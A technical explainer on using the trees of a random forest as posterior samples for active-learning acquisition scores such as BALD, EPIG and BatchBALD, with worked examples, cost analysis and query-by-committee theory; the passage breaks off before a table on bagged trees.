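# Using the trees of a random forest as posterior samples in active learning

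## Random forests and the choice of which examples to label

In active learning, a machine learning algorithm chooses which unlabelled examples to have labelled next. This is useful when examples are plentiful but labels are hard to obtain. For example, a chemist can list a million molecules in an afternoon but may need a day in the laboratory to measure one. A random forest is a prediction method that averages many decision trees, each grown on a resampled copy of the data with random restrictions on its splits. People who use random forests for active learning often rank the unlabelled examples by how much the trees disagree about them. The usual justification, from Bayesian statistics, treats each tree as a hypothesis about the data, sampled according to how plausible it is.

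### Growing a tree

A decision tree puts an example through a series of yes-or-no tests. Each test compares one feature (one column of the data table) with a threshold, for instance by checking whether a patient's age is at most 52. Each answer sends the example down the left or right branch until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction.

The algorithm that grows a tree starts with all the training examples in a single group. It tries features and thresholds, splits the group in two using the test that best separates the labels, and repeats the search within each new group. For classification, a common measure of separation is the Gini impurity, 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of class k in the group. A group of five examples of class A and five of class B has impurity 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. Suppose a test sends four of the A's left, and the last A and all five B's right. The left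 group has impurity 0, the right group has 1 − (1/36 + 25/36) ≈ 0.28, and the average weighted by group size is about 0.17. The test has lowered the impurity by 0.33, and the algorithm keeps it if no other candidate does better. For numerical targets, the procedure is the same but uses the squared error around the group's mean instead of the Gini impurity.

The algorithm never revises an earlier test. Changing a few examples can therefore alter a test near the top of the tree and everything below it, which is why single trees are unstable.

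In a regression tree, a leaf predicts the mean of its training values. In a classification tree, the probability of a class is the fraction of the leaf's training examples that belong to it, so a leaf with three A's and one B gives A a probability of 0.75. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2020) smooths this fraction by adding one to the count of every class, which turns 3/4 into 4/6. The correction matters most in small leaves. In a leaf with a single A, for example, it lowers the probability of A from 1 to 2/3.

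A fully grown tree has been split until each leaf holds training examples of a single class, or a single training value. If class probabilities are the plain fractions of each class in a leaf, every leaf of such a classification tree gives a probability of 0 or 1, even in regions where the real labels are mixed.

### From one tree to a forest

The statistician Leo Breiman published the random forest in 2001. His method makes the trees differ in two ways. First, it trains each tree on a bootstrap sample, which is drawn with replacement from the original dataset and is normally the same size. The chance that a given example misses all n draws is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is close to 0.37 for large n, so a typical tree learns from about 63% of the distinct examples. Second, the algorithm searches only a new random subset of the features at each split. Without this restriction, if one feature predicted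 much better than the rest, almost every tree would split on it first, and the trees would look alike near the top.

Both devices are meant to improve prediction. The developers of scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library for Python, explain in its user guide that the trees' errors become partly independent, so some of them cancel when the predictions are averaged, though bias sometimes increases slightly. This explanation does not concern uncertainty. Breiman built the method for accuracy, and researchers only later used the trees to measure uncertainty.

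In Breiman's random forest, each tree votes for one class, whereas scikit-learn averages the trees' predicted probabilities. The two methods give the same result for fully grown trees, because each tree puts all its probability on one class. If 30 of 100 such trees predict class A, the forest's probability for A is 0.3.

Many users keep the library's default settings, so these deserve a precise statement. scikit-learn's *RandomForestClassifier* and scikit-learn's *RandomForestRegressor* agree on all of the following but one:

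| Setting | Classifier | Regressor |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trees | 100 | 100 |
| Maximum depth | no limit | no limit |
| Minimum training examples in a leaf | 1 | 1 |
| Features searched at each split | square root of the total | all |
| Bootstrap | on | on |

The settings in the first three rows produce a hundred trees, fully grown except at leaves where identical inputs have different labels. The classifier and regressor differ in the fourth row. On a dataset with 16 features, the classifier searches 4 at each split and the regressor searches all 16. A default regression forest thus has no feature subsampling, and its trees differ almost entirely because of the bootstrap. The library's documentation describes this setting as equivalent to bagged trees. Bagging is the older method of averaging models fitted to bootstrap samples. For regression, Breiman had suggested searching a third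 of the features at each split.

The defaults in the table are current. scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026), released in June, changed how forests draw weighted examples, and scikit-learn's *Version 1.10* (2026), still in development in November, adds direct handling of categorical columns, but neither changes these defaults. The default number of trees was 10 before version 0.22, and some published code dates from then.

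Changing the number of features considered at each split changes how much the trees disagree, even when the data stay the same. Anyone who interprets that disagreement as a state of knowledge has to account for its dependence on this setting.

### The active learning loop

In the most common form of active learning, the candidates for labelling are a fixed set of unlabelled examples, the pool. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, describe the procedure as a cycle, which for a forest runs as follows:

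1. Train the forest on the examples that have labels so far.
2. Compute an acquisition score for every example in the pool, that is, a number that estimates how useful its label would be.
3. Query the example with the highest score, or a batch of high scorers. A person, an experiment or a simulation then supplies the label.
4. Add the newly labelled examples to the training data and train again.

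The cycle stops when the labelling budget runs out. The method's performance depends heavily on the second step, because a poorly chosen score can make it worse than picking examples at random.

*Scikit-Learn*, a tutorial for the Python active learning library Baal, implements the cycle in about thirty lines of code that train a forest to classify breast tumours from cell measurements. The program starts by labelling 10 random examples. It then repeatedly trains a forest, uses the trees' outputs to score how informative each unlabelled example is, and queries the 10 with the highest scores. With 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 labels, the forest correctly classified 92.2%, 96.6%, 94.1%, 95.1% and 96.1% of 205 test cases. A forest trained on the whole training set, which has nearly ten times as many examples as the last round used, reached 96.6%.

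This may be a success for active learning, but the tutorial includes no comparison with random choice, and the task could be easy enough that any 20 labels would do. The drop between the second and third rounds amounts to five test cases, which gives an idea of the noise in a single run. Baal's developers, who work mainly with images, say they have not run experiments on this setup.

### Hypotheses and what a label can teach

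Scoring an example by the information in its label requires a description of what the learner does not yet know, which Bayesian statistics provides. A hypothesis h is a candidate rule that assigns a probability p(y | x, h) to each possible label y for any input x. The prior p(h) is the weight of h before any data arrive. The likelihood is the probability that h assigns to the observed labels, which for independent examples is the product of p(yᵢ | xᵢ, h) over the training set. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the weights sum to one gives the posterior p(h | D), where D is the data.

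For example, suppose one coin is fair and another has heads on both sides. Someone picks one at random, so each hypothesis has prior 1/2, and flips it. It lands heads. The likelihood of heads is 0.5 for the fair coin and 1 for the two-headed one. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.25 and 0.5, which normalize to posteriors of 1/3 and 2/3. If the coin had landed tails, it would have to be the fair one.

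Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. It is measured in bits and calculated as H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible outcome. Flipping a coin known to be fair has an entropy of 1 bit, while flipping one known to be two-headed has an entropy of 0. Before the first flip, when the coin is equally likely to be either, the chance of heads is the average of 0.5 and 1, or 0.75. The entropy of that flip is −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.81 bits.

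Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one quantity lowers the entropy of another. The flip's entropy is 0.81 bits when the coin is unknown. Once the coin is known, the entropy is either 1 bit or 0 with equal chance, which averages 0.5 bits. The mutual information between the flip and the coin's identity is therefore 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits.

The gain can also be calculated from the entropy of the coin's identity, which starts at 1 bit. Heads, with probability 0.75, reduces it to 0.92 bits, and tails reduces it to zero. The expected remaining entropy is therefore 0.69 bits, and the expected gain is again 0.31 bits.

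Active learning aims to maximize the second version, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the hypothesis. Computing it directly would mean updating the model for every example in the pool and every label that example might have. Because the two versions are equal, we can compute the first instead, which needs only the predictions of the current hypotheses. BALD, a widely used acquisition score, is this mutual information with an example's label in place of the flip. EPIG, which Bickford Smith and colleagues proposed, instead measures information about the labels of future target examples.

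### Two predictions of 0.5

Suppose a model uses temperature and moisture to predict whether a seed will sprout, and it gives a probability of 0.5 at two settings. At the first setting, growers have planted 2,000 seeds and 1,000 sprouted, so every rule that still fits the data gives a probability close to 0.5 there. The second setting is in a temperature range that nobody has tried. Half of the posterior weight is on rules that predict every seed will sprout there, and half is on rules that predict none will, so the average is 0.5.

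The uncertainty at the first setting is aleatoric because it comes from randomness in the label itself and remains however much data the growers gather. Planting a 2,001st seed would teach them almost nothing. The uncertainty at the second setting is epistemic, meaning that more data could remove it, and a single seed would remove all of it.

Shaker and Hüllermeier express the distinction in the quantities from the coin example:

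total uncertainty = mutual information + average entropy under each hypothesis

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. It is the sum of an epistemic part, which is the mutual information between label and hypothesis, and an aleatoric part, which is the average entropy of the hypotheses' individual predictions. Both settings have a total of 1 bit. In the first, each hypothesis also has an entropy of about 1 bit, so the epistemic part is near 0. In the second, each hypothesis is certain, so the average entropy is 0 and the whole bit is epistemic. An acquisition score based only on the total would rank the two settings equally and could waste many of the available labels on the first.

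The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on which hypotheses are considered. Shaker and Hüllermeier further divide epistemic uncertainty into doubt about which available hypothesis is best and doubt about whether any of them is good. Mutual information measures only disagreement among the available hypotheses, so it is zero when they all make the same mistake.

### Trees in the role of hypotheses

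These formulas average over every hypothesis, weighted by the posterior. For most models that average can't be computed exactly, so the standard approach is to replace the posterior with a finite set of M hypotheses, each weighted 1/M. Getting such a set from a neural network takes extra work, such as passing each input through the network dozens of times with different connections switched off at random. A random forest already contains such a set in its trees. Shaker and Hüllermeier treat each tree as a hypothesis, and Baal's code likewise passes the trees' separate probabilities to its BALD function.

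The forest trained for prediction also serves as the committee, the set of models whose disagreement guides the queries, so the committee needs no extra training. The loop retrains the model in every round, so training needs to be fast. It usually is, because the labelled sets are usually small and the computer can grow the trees in parallel. On large datasets deep trees take much more computation, and scikit-learn's developers suggest gradient boosting, which builds shallow trees one after another, as a competitive alternative. But each boosted tree only corrects the errors of those before it, so the individual trees are not separate predictions of the label whose disagreement could guide the queries. Forests also suit tables of mixed measurements, because each test compares one column with a threshold, so a column in grams and a column in degrees need no common scale.

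A random forest has no explicit posterior. Its algorithm states no prior and does not weight trees by their likelihood. The trees differ because the algorithm resamples the data and, in the classifier, considers only some of the features at each split. There are theoretical reasons to regard the bootstrap as a kind of posterior, but they do not automatically extend to the rest of the algorithm. At the first seed setting, where the label is a coin toss, a fully grown tree still gives a probability of 0 or 1, and a hundred such trees may disagree there much as sound hypotheses would disagree at the second setting. The question is whether trees grown this way can serve as posterior samples well enough to choose the next label.

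## How acquisition scores are computed from individual trees

The scores all start from one table, with a row for each tree in the forest and a column for each input. Each cell holds the class probabilities that a tree gives at an input, written p(y | x, k) for tree k and input x. With K trees, the forest's own prediction is the average down the column:

p̂(y | x) = (1/K) Σₖ p(y | x, k)

Bickford Smith and colleagues, like Shaker and Hüllermeier, treat each tree as a hypothesis. Let T be the unknown index of the correct tree, where each of the K trees has probability 1/K of being correct. Information about the hypothesis is then information about T.

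The scores all assume that, given the tree, the labels of different inputs are independent. Under tree k, the probability of a pair of labels is therefore the product p(y | x, k) × p(y′ | x′, k), and one label can help to predict another only by changing the probabilities of the trees. The assumption fails when, for example, a faulty instrument adds the same error to two measurements, since no tree represents that error. BALD is computed for one label at a time, so the assumption matters mainly for EPIG and for scores of whole batches.

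The forest below has four trees, each of which assigns probability 1 to either class 0 or class 1. The inputs x1 and x2 are candidates for labelling. The target is an input whose label the user wants to predict.

| Tree | Vote at x1 | Vote at x2 | Vote at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### BALD

For a forest, BALD is the total uncertainty minus the trees' average entropy:

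BALD(x) = H[p̂(y | x)] − (1/K) Σₖ H[p(y | x, k)]

At x1 the trees split two against two, so the forest's probability is 0.5 and its entropy is 1 bit. Each tree is certain, so the average tree entropy is zero, and subtracting it leaves a score of 1 bit. The same calculation gives 1 bit for x2. If the trees had given class 1 probabilities of 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25, the average would still be 0.5, but each tree would have an entropy of 0.81 bits and the score would drop to 0.19 bits. If trees always vote with full confidence, the subtracted term is zero for every input.

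One bit here means that learning the label of x1 rules out half of the committee. Trees 3 and 4 are wrong if x1 belongs to class 1, and trees 1 and 2 are wrong if it belongs to class 0.

This reasoning assumes that the learner keeps the same trees and reweights them by Bayes' rule, but a real active learning loop discards the forest and grows a new one on the enlarged dataset. Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth (2024), in *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning*, describe this as a general problem with BALD and EPIG: both assume an exact Bayesian update, and the further the actual update departs from it, the less the score reflects how informative a label will be. With confident trees, the exact update would be a poor way to learn. Each tree gives zero likelihood to any label it didn't vote for, so one mislabelled example would eliminate every tree that had voted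 for its true class.

### EPIG

BALD gives equal credit for distinguishing between any trees, whether or not their differences affect the predictions the user needs. Labeling x2 would leave either trees 1 and 3 or trees 2 and 4. The two trees in either pair still disagree about the target, so the label would not help predict it.

Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that the mismatch can be arbitrarily large. In their example, only the values of a smooth random function between 0 and 1 matter, but the learner takes noisy measurements at the points M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². As M grows, the information these measurements give about the whole function goes to infinity, while the information they give about its value at any point between 0 and 1 goes to zero.

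EPIG therefore measures the mutual information between the candidate's label y and the label y* of a target input x*, averaged over targets. For a forest, the probability of a pair of labels is

p̂(y, y* | x, x*) = (1/K) Σₖ p(y | x, k) p(y* | x*, k)

and the score, averaged over M sampled targets, is

EPIG(x) = (1/M) Σ over x* of Σ over y, y* of p̂(y, y*) log [p̂(y, y*) / (p̂(y) p̂(y*))]

In the example, x1 and the target have the labels (1, 1) or (0, 0), each with probability 0.5. If the two labels were independent, each of these pairs would have probability 0.25. The logarithm is log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 in both cases, so x1 has an EPIG of 1 bit. For x2 and the target, all four pairs of labels have probability 0.25, as they would under independence, so x2 has an EPIG of 0.

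The calculation depends on which tree cast which vote. Reordering the target's votes to 1, 0, 1, 0 would make x2 the useful candidate and x1 the useless one, even though each class would get the same number of votes. A program that stores only the forest's averaged probabilities therefore cannot compute EPIG.

The targets need no labels. If the pool resembles the inputs that the model will meet later, a random subset of it can supply them. Otherwise the user can provide a separate set, such as patient records that privacy rules keep away from annotators. Bickford Smith and colleagues also cover the case where the pool has typical examples of each class, but in the wrong proportions. They sample targets from the pool with the weights

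w(x*) = Σ over y* of (desired share of y*) × (predicted probability of y* at x*) / (average predicted probability of y* over the pool)

If a class should make up half the targets but has an average predicted probability of 0.1 in the pool, an input that certainly belongs to it gets a weight of 5.

EPIG can also be understood in terms of log loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability that a prediction gave to the correct class. *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (Hu and Mussmann, 2025) shows that the expected log loss on a set of target inputs after acquiring one label equals a constant minus that label's average mutual information with the targets. The label with the highest EPIG therefore reduces the expected loss the most. Like BALD, EPIG avoids retraining the model for every possible label. But the expectation uses the model's own probabilities, so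 if the forest is overconfident, the expected loss that EPIG minimizes will differ from the loss that the user sees.

### Why EPIG never exceeds BALD

A short proof by Bickford Smith and colleagues, from their 2024 paper, uses the chain rule for mutual information. By this rule, the information that y gives about a pair of quantities is the information it gives about one of them, plus whatever it adds about the other once the first is known. Applying the rule to the pair (T, y*) in both orders gives

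I(y; T) + I(y; y* | T) = I(y; y*) + I(y; T | y*)

The term I(y; y* | T) is zero because the labels are independent given the tree. The term I(y; T | y*) is a mutual information, so it cannot be negative. Therefore I(y; y*) ≤ I(y; T). Here I(y; T) is the BALD score, and averaging I(y; y*) over targets gives the EPIG score.

The scores differ by I(y; T | y*), the information that separates trees with the same prediction for the target. This gap is the whole bit at x2 and zero at x1. According to the paper, the scores are equal if each hypothesis corresponds to a different target label. The example shows that this condition is not necessary, because the scores are equal at x1 even though two trees share each target vote.

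### Scoring a batch with BatchBALD

Laboratories and annotators often label several examples at once, and retraining after every label may take too long. The simplest way to fill a batch is to take the candidates with the highest BALD scores, but this can select redundant examples. If the pool contains an exact copy of x1, both score 1 bit and could fill a batch of two, although the second label would only repeat the first.

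Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, replace the sum of the separate scores by the information that all the labels together give about the hypothesis. For a batch of b inputs and a forest, this is

BatchBALD(x₁, …, x_b) = H[y₁, …, y_b] − Σᵢ (1/K) Σₖ H[p(yᵢ | xᵢ, k)]

The subtracted part is a simple sum because the labels are independent given the tree. The joint entropy H[y₁, …, y_b] has no such shortcut. The program has to go through the possible combinations of labels and compute each one's probability by multiplying within each tree and then averaging over trees:

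p̂(y₁, …, y_b) = (1/K) Σₖ Πᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, k)

For x1 and its copy, the only possible combinations are (1, 1) and (0, 0), each with probability 0.5, so the batch scores 1 bit. For x1 and x2, all four combinations have probability 0.25, so the batch scores 2 bits, enough to identify the tree. In both cases the separate BALD scores add up to 2 bits. BatchBALD cannot exceed that sum, because a joint entropy is at most the sum of the separate entropies.

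BatchBALD removes the redundancy, but its score, like BALD's, does not depend on the target. It scores the batch of x1 and x2 higher than the batch of x1 and its copy, although both batches give exactly 1 bit of information about the target's label.

There are about 10³³ ways to choose 10 inputs from a pool of 10,000, so Kirsch and colleagues build the batch greedily, starting with the highest-scoring input and repeatedly adding the one that raises the joint score most. They prove that the score is submodular, meaning that an input adds no more to a large batch than it would to a smaller one contained in it. For such scores, a classical theorem guarantees that the greedy batch reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible score. This guarantee does not extend to the accuracy of the retrained model.

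The number of label combinations is still a difficulty, since five inputs with 10 classes have 100,000. The implementation by Kirsch and colleagues typically evaluates every combination for about the first four inputs, then samples 10,000 combinations. In the doctoral thesis *Advancing Deep Active Learning & Data Subset Selection*, Kirsch (2023) reports running times for a pool of 10,000 inputs with 10 classes and 20 sampled models. Selecting the inputs with the top BALD scores took 0.2 seconds, while BatchBALD took over nine minutes for a batch of 10 and more than eight hours for a batch of 500. Kirsch concludes that BatchBALD rarely scales beyond batches of 5 to 10.

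The number of combinations stays small if every tree assigns probability 1 to a single class for each candidate. Each tree then puts all its probability on one combination, so K trees produce at most K combinations, however many classes there are. The program only has to group the trees by their votes so far and split each group by its trees' votes on the next candidate. In the example, x1 creates the groups {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and x2 splits both. The limit of K combinations doesn't apply to trees with mixed leaves or smoothed probabilities.

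*Speeding Up BatchBALD* (2023) gives an approximation that takes less computation. Its simplest version, 2-BALD, uses only pairs of inputs. Because labels are independent given the tree, it amounts to adding up the BALD scores and subtracting the mutual information between each pair of labels. This is correct for any batch of two, but for three copies of x1 it gives 3 − 3 = 0 bits instead of 1, because it subtracts the same overlap too many times.

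The joint score also requires that the same K models predict every input. With neural networks that switch off connections at random, each sampled network must therefore keep the same connections off for every input. In his thesis, Kirsch used several sets of 100 sampled networks to score 1,000 images of digits as candidates for the tenth place in a batch. The scores differed more between sets of networks than between images, so mixing the sets would have made the choice almost random. A trained forest uses the same trees for every input, so the program only has to keep them in the same order.

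Joint scoring does not always prevent repeated queries. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) includes an example with noisy labels in which BatchBALD selects the same location twice. This can happen because a second noisy label from the same location can still add information. In the earlier coin example, one flip of the unknown coin gives 0.31 bits about its identity and two flips give 0.55, so the repeat adds 0.24 bits. Repeating a measurement may be sensible in a noisy experiment, but querying a duplicate record that is certain to have the same label is a waste. Under the independence assumption, both cases get the same score. If every tree predicts a single label with certainty, an exact duplicate always adds zero.

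### A kernel for regression forests

A regression tree predicts a number, so there are no class votes to count. Many earlier batch methods for regression with neural networks compare inputs using the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights. Trees have no useful derivatives of this kind, because moving a threshold slightly usually changes nothing unless it puts an example in a different leaf.

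*Black-Box Batch Active Learning for Regression* (Kirsch, 2023) gets around this by treating the choice of tree as the only unknown. The forest's K trees stay fixed after training. The paper assumes that one of them is the "true" tree and gives its index T a uniform distribution. It represents T by a vector e of length K, with a 1 in position T and zeros elsewhere.

Let m(x) = (μ₁(x), …, μ_K(x)) be the list of the trees' predictions at x. The true tree's prediction is the inner product of m(x) and e, which simply picks out entry T. This expression is linear in e, so its derivative with respect to e exists and is just m(x). Under uniform weights, the covariance matrix of e has 1/K − 1/K² on the diagonal and −1/K² elsewhere. Multiplying it by m(x) on one side and m(x′) on the other gives

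k(x, x′) = (1/K) Σₖ μₖ(x) μₖ(x′) − μ̄(x) μ̄(x′)

where μ̄ is the forest's average prediction. This is the ordinary empirical covariance of the trees' predictions at the two inputs. It is also a kernel, that is, a similarity function whose values for any set of inputs form a valid covariance matrix. When x and x′ are the same, it equals the variance of the trees' predictions at that input, which is the between-tree spread. Batch methods that work from a kernel can therefore run on a forest without any access to derivatives.

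If the votes in the four-tree example were numerical predictions, the kernel would be 0.25 for x1 with itself and with the target, and 0 for x1 with x2. These values follow the same pattern as the EPIG scores.

To turn the kernel into an information score, Kirsch assumes that each label is the true tree's prediction plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². If Σ is the matrix of kernel values for a batch, its labels have covariance Σ + σ²I, where I is the identity matrix. The entropy of a Gaussian depends on the logarithm of the determinant of its covariance. Subtracting the entropy of the noise leaves

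score = ½ log det(I + Σ/σ²)

A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same covariance, so the score is an upper bound on the information about T.

For a single input, the formula reduces to ½ log(1 + k(x, x)/σ²). If the noise is the same everywhere, this ranks inputs exactly as the between-tree variance does, and the value of σ² makes no difference. For batches it matters a great deal, as the scores for the four-tree example show:

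| Noise variance σ² | x1 and its copy | x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.0143 bits | 0.0144 bits |
| 0.25 | 0.79 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 0.01 | 2.84 bits | 4.70 bits |

When the noise is large, a duplicate scores almost as well as a different input, because each label gives little information and averaging two measurements helps. When the noise is small, a different input scores much higher than a duplicate. The last row also shows how loose the upper bound can be. Identifying one tree among four takes only 2 bits, but the Gaussian formula gives a higher value because it treats the four sets of predictions as a continuous distribution.

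The noise variance σ² must be estimated separately, for example from repeated measurements or errors on held-out data, because the trees do not provide it. Each tree predicts a single number, and most leaves of a fully grown regression tree hold only one training value, which cannot show how much repeated labels for the same input would vary.

EPIG has a similar form. For Gaussian labels, Bickford Smith and colleagues give a formula that simplifies to −½ log(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the candidate's noisy label and the target's noisy label. With σ² = 0.25, the correlation between x1 and the target is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so its score is 0.21 bits. For x2, the correlation and the score are both zero.

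Kirsch acknowledges that probably none of the trees is the true model, since there are few of them and the real relationship may not have the form of a tree. He argues that active learning only needs to measure how much the trees disagree. He also offers a version in which the truth can be any weighted mixture of the trees, with weights that follow a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over proportions). With the parameters he chooses, this gives the same kernel multiplied by one half.

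Halving the kernel leaves the ranking of single inputs unchanged. In a batch, it has the same effect as doubling the noise variance σ², so the two versions can choose different batches if σ² is the same for both. Under Kirsch's answer, there is no true tree to identify, so the score no longer measures information in the strict sense. Experiments are needed to determine whether disagreement indicates how much the forest would learn from a label. A user with evidence about individual trees could weight them unequally, and Kirsch suggests validation losses as one source of that evidence.

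### Computing cost

The trees' predictions only need to be computed once per round. The remaining computation depends on the number of candidates (N), trees (K), classes (C), targets (M) and inputs in the batch (b). In the table, S is the number of label combinations that BatchBALD samples when there are too many to enumerate.

| Score | Work per round, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| BALD | N × K × C |
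| EPIG | N × M × K × C² |
| BatchBALD, general | N × K × b × C × min(Cᵇ, S) |
| BatchBALD, fully confident trees | N × K × b |
| Gaussian log-determinant, greedy | N × K × b |

The last row assumes that the program updates the determinant after each choice instead of recomputing it, and that the batch and the forest are both much smaller than the pool.

For 10,000 candidates, 100 trees and two classes, BALD takes about 2 million operations, and EPIG with 100 targets takes about 400 million. With 11 classes, BALD takes about 11 million and EPIG about 12 billion. EPIG's computation grows with the square of the number of classes, which led Hu and Mussmann to convert their image and text datasets to two-class problems. On a small pool, EPIG's extra computation is unlikely to matter when each label requires a day in the laboratory.

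### Limits of a finite committee

The information that labels give about T cannot exceed the entropy of T, which is log K. For 100 trees the limit is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits, whatever the batch size, and doubling the number of trees raises it by only one bit. Seven well-chosen binary labels can completely separate 100 confident trees, because 2⁷ = 128. Every other candidate then adds no information, so the greedy algorithm fills the rest of the batch arbitrarily. For 10 trees, scikit-learn's old default, the limit is 3.32 bits and four labels can be enough.

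More generally, Hu and Mussmann note that the number of posterior samples needed to estimate a batch's joint probabilities grows exponentially with batch size. Their method, Partial Batch Label Sampling, never estimates the joint probability of more than two labels. After choosing an input, it draws several possible labels for it from the model, retrains one copy of the model on each, and uses the retrained copies to choose the next input. With forests, the method would grow fresh trees at every step, so the ceiling would apply to each choice separately rather than to the whole batch. With 10 copies and a batch of 10, it would grow about 100 forests per round. Hu and Mussmann tested the method with Bayesian logistic regression, which takes little computation to update.

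The number of trees, K, also limits the rank of the covariance kernel matrix. At each input, the trees' deviations from their average sum to zero, so the last deviation follows from the other K − 1, and the rank is at most K − 1. With 100 trees and a batch of 500 inputs, the rank is at most 99, so for most inputs the trees' deviations are linear combinations of their deviations at other inputs.

Even a single input's score contains an error because the number of trees is limited. This error is measured against the score from an infinitely large forest grown in the same way from the same data. If each tree votes for one class with full confidence, BALD equals the entropy of the vote shares. With few trees, chance tends to make these shares more uneven than in the infinite forest, which lowers the entropy. A standard approximation for the average error is −(m − 1)/(2K) nats (one nat is about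 1.44 bits), where m is the number of classes that receive votes and K is the number of trees.

For EPIG, the error goes in the opposite direction. Mutual information is the sum of two separate entropies minus a joint entropy, and the joint entropy involves up to m × m* combinations, where m* is the number of classes receiving votes at the target. If the votes at the two inputs are independent, the true score is zero, and the same approximation gives an average error of

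[(m·m* − 1) − (m − 1) − (m* − 1)] / 2K = (m − 1)(m* − 1) / 2K

Coincidences between the two columns of votes look like a real connection. For 100 trees, the approximate errors are:

| Classes receiving votes at each input | BALD | EPIG, independent votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.005 nats (−0.007 bits) | +0.005 nats (+0.007 bits) |
| 11 | −0.05 nats (−0.07 bits) | +0.5 nats (+0.72 bits) |

With two classes, these errors are negligible compared with sampling noise. If 30% of the trees in an infinite forest would vote for class 1, the share among 100 trees typically varies by 4.6 percentage points, which changes the entropy by about 0.06 bits.

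The error in EPIG is serious with 11 classes, as in one of the datasets on which Bickford Smith and colleagues tested forests, because 100 trees are too few to accurately estimate the probabilities of 121 pairs of candidate and target classes. If the votes are spread evenly over the classes, a direct calculation gives an error of about 0.57 nats (0.83 bits) for a candidate that carries no information about the target.

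This error grows with the number of classes that receive votes, so it affects the ranking of candidates. When votes at the target cover all 11 classes, the error adds about 0.05 nats to the score of an uninformative candidate with votes for two classes, and about 0.5 nats if the candidate has votes for all 11. EPIG from a small forest therefore tends to favour inputs with widely scattered votes. Sampling more targets does not remove this bias, because it is present for each target, but growing 1,000 trees instead of 100 reduces it roughly tenfold.

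## Theory of what the trees are samples of

Query by committee, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed in 1992, chooses queries by how much a committee of models disagrees. There is a proof that it saves labels, but the proof requires committee members drawn from the true posterior, and the trees of a random forest are not. Later statistical work interprets the trees as exact posterior samples, but of something other than the true relationship between inputs and labels.

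### Query by committee

In *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997) assume that the true rule is drawn from a class of rules according to a prior the learner knows, and that labels have no noise. Each label eliminates the rules that contradict it, and the remaining rules form the version space. A rule's likelihood is either 1 or 0, so the posterior is the prior restricted to the version space.

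Unlabelled examples arrive one at a time. For each, the algorithm draws two rules independently from the posterior. It queries the label if their predictions differ and otherwise discards the example. It stops after discarding enough examples in a row. When rules with a fraction F of the posterior probability predict one label and the rest predict the other, the two drawn rules disagree with probability 2F(1 − F). This probability is highest at F = 0.5, as is the entropy of the label, so the algorithm favours informative examples without computing a score.

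The theorem has two main conditions. The class of rules must have a finite VC dimension d, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. Each query must also be expected to gain at least g bits, whatever the earlier answers were. Then, with probability above 1 − δ, the final error is below ε and the algorithm uses fewer than

n = (10(d + 1)/g) ln(4m/δ)

labels. Here m is the limit on the number of unlabelled examples, which grows slightly faster than 1/ε. The number of labels grows only with the logarithm of m. For d = 10, g = 0.67 and δ = 0.05, reducing the error from 1% to 0.1% raises the limit from about 3,700 labels to about 4,100, while the limit on unlabelled examples rises from 83 million to 1.1 billion. The constants are too large for planning a real project, but the slow growth in labels is a large advantage over random choice. For a rule with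 a single threshold, the error after n random labels falls only in proportion to 1/n.

The proof shows that queries must become rarer as learning goes on, because the total information in m random labels grows only with the logarithm of m, while each query adds about g bits. Rare queries imply rare errors because, from the learner's point of view, the true rule is a draw from the posterior. The chance that two committee members disagree about a random input therefore equals the chance that one member is wrong about it. Without this equality, the members could agree on most inputs and still often be wrong.

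Freund and colleagues show that g is at least 0.67 bits for one geometric class of rules, in any number of dimensions, and extend the result to perceptrons (simple linear classifiers) under distributions close to uniform. They also cover the case where the learner's prior is wrong. If no set of rules is more than λ times as probable under the true prior as under the learner's, the limit on unlabelled examples rises by a factor of about λ², and the limit on labels rises by an amount proportional to log λ. If the learner's prior excludes the true rule, no finite λ satisfies the condition on the priors.

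The paper leaves noisy labels as an open problem, and trees of unlimited depth have no finite VC dimension. Query by committee also filters a random stream, so its queries reflect how common different inputs are, whereas the usual loop picks the highest-scoring example in the pool. Freund and colleagues show why this matters with a problem that has two unknown thresholds. The most informative query about either threshold always gains one bit, so a learner that maximizes information gain can keep querying one threshold and never learn the other, and its error then stays above a constant. EPIG later addressed this weakness in BALD.

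### Bagged trees in place of posterior draws

Drawing from the posterior takes too much computation for most interesting models. *Diverse Ensembles for Active Learning* (Melville and Mooney, 2004) describes how Abe and Mamitsuka avoided this in 1998 with query by bagging, which builds the committee from models trained on bootstrap samples. *Multi-class Ensemble-Based Active Learning* (Körner and Wrobel) explains that the learning algorithm is typically a deterministic tree builder, and that the query is chosen at random from the examples that split the votes most evenly. The committee's randomness therefore comes from the choice of training data instead of the choice of hypothesis.

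A small example shows what this changes. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the true rule assigns class 1 to every input above some threshold. The learner has four labels: class 0 at 0.1 and 0.4, and class 1 at 0.6 and 0.9. With a uniform prior, the posterior for the threshold is uniform between 0.4 and 0.6. A tree, however, places its threshold halfway between the highest class 0 example and the lowest class 1 example in its bootstrap sample. Counting all 256 possible samples gives the following committee:

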